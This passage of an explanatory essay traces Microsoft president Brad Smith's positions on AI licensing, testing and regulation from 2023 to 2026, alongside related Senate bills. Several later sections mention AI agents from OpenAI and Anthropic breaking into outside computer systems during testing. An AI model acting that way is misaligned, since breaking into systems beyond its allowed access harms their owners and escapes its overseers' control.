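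"I'm not asking for trust," Smith said, adding that he hoped Microsoft would earn it. "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, and Smith said he meant the one in the senators' framework. Hawley then asked him to promise that Microsoft would keep its chatbots away from anyone under 18, and Smith again declined.

Smith's objection to the higher age limit was reasonable, because the limit would have kept older teenagers from a useful tool. But a future licence was a poor answer to Hawley's question. Smith's plan would have required OpenAI to get the licence for the underlying model. Bing Chat was an application, so Microsoft would have needed a licence for it only if the law classed it among the highest-risk applications, and even then the licence might not have set a minimum age.

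Supporting a law also puts a company at less of a disadvantage than acting alone. A law that raised the minimum age for chatbots would bind Microsoft's competitors too, whereas if Smith had promised to raise it, only Microsoft would have lost its younger users. Microsoft sometimes accepted obligations before the law required them, as it had with the White House commitments in July, but it would not commit to the one immediate change to its own product that Hawley pressed for.

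### What became of the framework

Blumenthal hoped for a law by the end of 2023. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said at the same hearing that senators were "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take "baby steps". Blumenthal and Hawley do not appear to have introduced their whole framework as a single bill, and Congress did not create the licensing regime it proposed.

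On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released such a system without complying, including as open source, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

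This is weaker than a licence. The department would test a system and report the risks to its developer, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a release over poor results. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommended licensing requirements and could propose a new agency. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

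A year later the senators were still trying to get a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quoted their letter to congressional leaders, in which they cited recent break-ins by AI agents and warned, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress should not stifle innovation, and signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

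Blumenthal was still urging support for the bill at a hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley had just announced another bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That proposal is close to Hartzog's argument about defective products. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House, and President Trump called them "morally binding". The commitments were a half measure by Hartzog's reasoning, because nobody could enforce them.

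Other senators were working on a broader law that would make companies responsible for designing safe products, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

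In December 2026 the United States still had no AI licensing agency established by law, but Congress had proposals for one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the executive branch apparently already had some informal control over releases.

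Schiff's bill is the closest of these to what Smith requested in 2023. But Smith wanted an independent agency, and a regulator inside the Commerce Department would normally answer to a secretary chosen by the president.

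## Competitiveness in May 2025, and Smith's calls for rules since

Smith returned to the Senate in May 2025. Congress had not enacted the licensing framework he had endorsed, and his subject was now economic competition. In his written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he described AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention, such as electricity, that changes almost every part of an economy.

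Smith concluded from three industrial revolutions since the 1700s that the country that gains the most from a technology is the one that adopts it most quickly and widely, which is not always the one that invented it. He thought the United States overtook Britain in the 1800s by using electricity and machine tools more broadly than anyone else. This spread in use, called diffusion, can be slow. Smith wrote that more than 700 million people still have no electricity at home, almost 150 years after Edison's lightbulb.

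Smith had remarked in 2023 that countries gain most by adopting technology, and in 2025 he built his whole statement around that idea. He argued that the United States had to win at both innovation and diffusion, and export AI to its allies. He kept his three-layer AI stack but now described the layers as supporting one another. Data centres allow companies to build and run models, other people build applications on those models, and sales of the applications pay for more data centres.

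This argument is compatible with licensing frontier models. A country that grows rich by using AI in hospitals and tax offices loses little if the newest model spends a few extra weeks in testing. People may also adopt AI faster if they trust it. But Smith expected "the fastest first mover" to win the export part of the race, which gives exporters good reason to dislike waiting for approval.

### What Smith wanted from Congress

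Smith had several practical requests:

- **Permits.** The American economy relied on 50-year-old electrical infrastructure. Smith wanted standard procedures for federal permits, predictable deadlines, and one lead agency to see each application through.
- **Electricians.** Microsoft estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade. Smith suggested using existing federal training funds and tax incentives.
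- **Research.** He asked for more money for basic research, through the National Science Foundation and universities.
- **Public data.** He wanted the government to open its datasets for training AI models, which he said would help start-ups and academics as well as large companies.
- **Training.** Smith proposed a national goal of making AI training accessible to every American. Microsoft was on course to teach basic AI skills to 2.5 million people in 2025.

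Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year, over half of it in the United States, so it would have benefited directly from faster permits and more electricians. That benefit doesn't count against the requests, because a shortage of electricians also delays Microsoft's competitors and anyone else who needs a new power line.

Smith complained that federal permitting involved "complex, unpredictable, multi-year reviews". Critics of AI licensing feared the same kind of reviews from the agency he had proposed in 2023. He could consistently want quick permits for power lines and careful licensing for AI models, because the two pose different dangers. But his licensing plan, unlike his plan for permits, set no deadline.

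### Exports and the Huawei precedent

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for AI chips and model weights, which capped the number of advanced chips many countries could buy. Smith wanted export controls that protected national security without such caps. He argued that other countries would build on American technology only if they could count on a steady supply of it.

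The committee was receptive to this request. Cruz and Cantwell had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the rule. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Cruz said it would have "crippled" American companies' ability to sell AI abroad, and that President Trump planned to rescind it. Cantwell also warned of "another Huawei", referring to the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment other countries had installed in their networks before the United States pressed them to remove it. Smith cited Huawei too, which fitted his view that the first supplier into a market is hard to displace.

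The comparison works better for data centres than for models. A country that has built its data centres around one company's chips would find them expensive to replace, as it would a phone network, but a business that sends prompts to a model over the internet can often switch to another.

In 2023 Smith had presented export controls mainly as leverage, but in 2025 he put more weight on reaching customers in friendly countries. He still wanted advanced chips to go to secure data centres, a condition of the data-centre licence he had proposed in 2023. In a written answer to Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, he said that rules should not "unnecessarily hinder the global diffusion of U.S. AI".

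### Standards and prior approval

When senators asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards for AI, Smith said yes and Altman said no. Asked about a heavy-handed system of approval before release, Altman called it "disastrous". Two years earlier, the first reform he proposed to the Senate was a new agency with the power to grant and withdraw licences.

Altman's prepared statement did not mention that agency. He wrote that advanced AI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe", and offered OpenAI's own testing and transparency as the way to make it safe. He also wanted to release "very capable models" as open source. At the hearing he put the statement aside, said Cruz had inspired him, and told the senators that he did not want to live in Europe either. The question about prior approval was leading, and a person could reject a heavy-handed licence but accept a light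 one. Still, Altman had publicly turned against the kind of control he once asked for, while Smith left his licensing proposal out of his written statement without disowning it.

Nine senators sent Smith written questions after the hearing. Cantwell asked whether he supported the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. The administration had by then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Smith said he did and called its work to "establish rigorous safety standards" crucial. He also promised to work with her on a federal privacy law, which Microsoft had advocated since 2005.

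These answers show that Smith still supported some regulation. A privacy law would bind Microsoft, and a licensing authority would need agreed standards to judge a model. But supporting an institute that writes standards commits a company to much less than asking for an agency that can keep its product off the market.

### Why the licence disappeared

Smith may have changed his mind. The best evidence comes from February 2026, when he told a summit in India that AI companies can act responsibly on child safety and jobs without a law to make them, as Hersey (2026) reported for MLex. In 2023, when Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children, Smith had pointed to a future licensing obligation. The two remarks are in tension, although a company can behave well without a law and still think its competitors need one. The evidence on frontier models suggests that he did not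 change his mind. He supported standards in 2025, and within five months of the India summit he was again saying that someone should assess these models before release.

The hearing's subject offers a simpler explanation. Smith wrote that the notice for the hearing "aptly refers to an 'AI race'", and he answered on those terms. In 2023 Blumenthal had asked him to comment on a framework centred on licensing, but nobody gave him such a text in 2025. Still, Cruz devoted much of his opening statement to regulation, so if Smith still thought licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", he had an obvious opportunity to argue that it would help the United States win.

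That argument would have been awkward to make to Cruz, who had just called companies foolish for supporting measures far milder than a licence. He contrasted American enterprise with "the command and control policies of Europe" and said that even "the supposedly benign kind" of regulation must not choke innovation. He pointed out that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50 percent larger. Cruz credited this to technology and shale, though the growth of shale gas is weak evidence about how to regulate software.

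Microsoft wanted permits and looser chip export controls from the same Congress and administration. Smith took care to praise Trump's executive orders on permitting technology, skilled trades and AI education, and his 2019 order on AI research. But he was willing to disagree with the administration in writing, at least on matters that affected Microsoft's costs and recruitment. When Schatz asked about expanding coal power for AI, Smith replied that Microsoft saw no business case for it. He told Cantwell that outdated immigration policies forced talented graduates to leave the country.

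The hearing's subject and its politics are hard to separate, because the chairman who ran it disliked regulation. Together they explain why Smith left licensing out of his statement better than a change of mind does. The omission also suggests a limit to what he would risk for licensing, since he had earlier argued for it before senators who wanted it.

Microsoft's business had changed too. In 2023 a model licence would have applied first to OpenAI, but Smith's 2025 statement lists Microsoft among the companies that make AI models. A licence would by then have affected Microsoft more directly, which may have been another reason to keep quiet. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Smith began to call for government checks again when Microsoft had even more models to check.

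### Regulation without rules

In May 2026 Microsoft signed agreements to work with two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, on testing its frontier models and assessing their safeguards, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). In 2023 Smith had proposed that outside experts test models as a condition of a licence, and Microsoft was now arranging something similar by agreement.

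Anthropic's Mythos model had made such testing more urgent because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On his podcast, Tools and Weapons, Smith used *The Economist*'s phrase "Mythos Moment" for the point at which regulators and politicians had to think about AI safety. His guest was Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advised both Microsoft and Anthropic.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* that in June the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary review of models before release and expressly avoided a licensing system. Yet the government had shown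 that it could take a model off the market, and it had published no criteria for doing so.

Smith told Nolan that this was "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He thought the government was right to act on the risk it had found and that frontier models need assessment before release. He complained that export controls were the only tool officials had. Congress had not designed these controls for a model that anyone can use over the internet, and lawyers doubted they would have survived a challenge in court.

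According to Smith, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable. When it refused, they used an export control to keep the model from everyone, including Americans. But many foreign politicians took the episode as proof that Washington could cut them off from American AI. Smith worried about that impression because "people will not buy what we have to sell" unless they are sure of the supply.

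Smith was thus using his 2025 argument for exports to argue for regulation. A company that promises foreign customers reliable access cannot keep that promise if the government can withdraw a model under unpublished rules. Published rules might still lead to a withdrawal, but companies and their customers could prepare for it. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," Smith said. He asked for rules that were not "heavy-handed", which could mean anything from a notification duty to a narrow licence.

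He also said that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation", which was the closest he came to explaining his own silence a year earlier. By July 2026 asking for rules was less risky, because the Trump administration had already begun to control the release of models and Smith could present legislation as a way to make that control predictable.

### Milk, washing machines and frontier models

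Smith's demands became more specific in the autumn, after the break-ins by AI agents. On 23 September he told Bloomberg that he supported independent safety evaluators, according to Sina's Chinese-language account of the interview, *微软总裁布拉德·史密斯支持独立评估AI安全，还要确保系统处于人类控制之下* (2026). In a BBC podcast released on 11 October, he said that a washing machine was "subject to more safety rules than AI" and that milk, too, had to pass inspection. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures he wanted.

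One proposal was an emergency brake for any AI system that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Both the companies running the models and the underlying cloud infrastructure would have a brake. This is the safety brake Smith proposed in 2023, with the same two levels, though the mention of autonomous devices may extend it beyond the large networks he suggested starting with then.

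He also wanted the law to require incident reports. If AI agents break into someone's computers, the company responsible should have to tell the victim, as companies already must after many data breaches. The senators' 2023 framework, most of which Smith had supported, had required developers to report harmful incidents. His new version focuses more on the people harmed, who need to know quickly so they can change passwords and look for damage.

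Smith thought the most important measure was approval by government evaluators before a frontier model's release. "We know how to do this for other products," he said, citing milk and passenger aircraft. Constantin reports that Smith asked whether evaluators should approve models, but his examples strongly suggest he thought they should. If the evaluators could refuse approval, it would effectively be a licence, very similar to the licence to deploy that he had described to Ossoff.

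Revell (2026) used Smith's comparison with milk as a headline, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. The comparison is less accurate for AI applications, since Smith himself had argued in 2023 that existing law already covered most of the harm they could do. He was pointing to a gap at the model layer, where American law had no general requirement to pass an inspection before release. Even there, milk is as imperfect a comparison as aircraft, because dairy inspectors know which bacteria to look for, while it is less clear what an inspector of AI models should look for.

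Requiring approval before release would also not have prevented the incidents that made Smith's campaign urgent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, before a developer would seek approval. An emergency brake might have helped, but the one Smith described was for AI that controls devices or infrastructure, and a model under evaluation might control neither. Of his three measures, incident reports fit these cases best, but they take effect only after the damage. A rule to prevent such break-ins would have to cover how developers contain models during training and testing. Smith's 2023 idea of notifying an authority about training runs was closer to that, although notification alone would not contain a model.

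Smith thought Britain should lead the effort to write global rules because its AI Security Institute had the strongest technical ability to test models. He also considered it an advantage that the US government viewed Britain differently from the EU. Microsoft already worked with the institute, which Sunak's government had founded, under a testing agreement signed in May. Smith may well have been right about the institute's ability, but the approval he described binds a company only if the evaluator has legal power to refuse it.

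In Dublin on 13 October, before an international AI summit, Smith told reporters that industry and governments must "act with urgency" on "real and effective safety standards", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) reported that on the same visit he called for regulation while still arguing that AI would spread slowly. He made his case that month mostly in interviews, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog listed no October post by him with a detailed plan like the company's 2023 paper.

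Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges such as the White House accord of September 2026 were a good step but no longer enough. Microsoft had accepted President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, but it is unclear whether the company signed this accord.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | For highly capable models and the data centres that host them; at the hearing, also for the highest-risk applications | None in his written statement | Government approval before a frontier model's release, which would amount to a licence if evaluators could refuse |
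| **Regulator** | An independent federal agency | None in his written statement | Global rules led by Britain, drawing on its AI Security Institute |
| **Brakes** | Compulsory for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Not among his three priorities | Compulsory for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices |
| **Testing** | By the developer and outside experts before release, as a possible licence condition | Support for NIST standards and, in a later written answer, for CAISI | By government evaluators before release |
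| **Incident reports** | Part of the senators' framework, most of which he supported | Not among his three priorities | A legal duty, including telling the victims of break-ins by AI agents |
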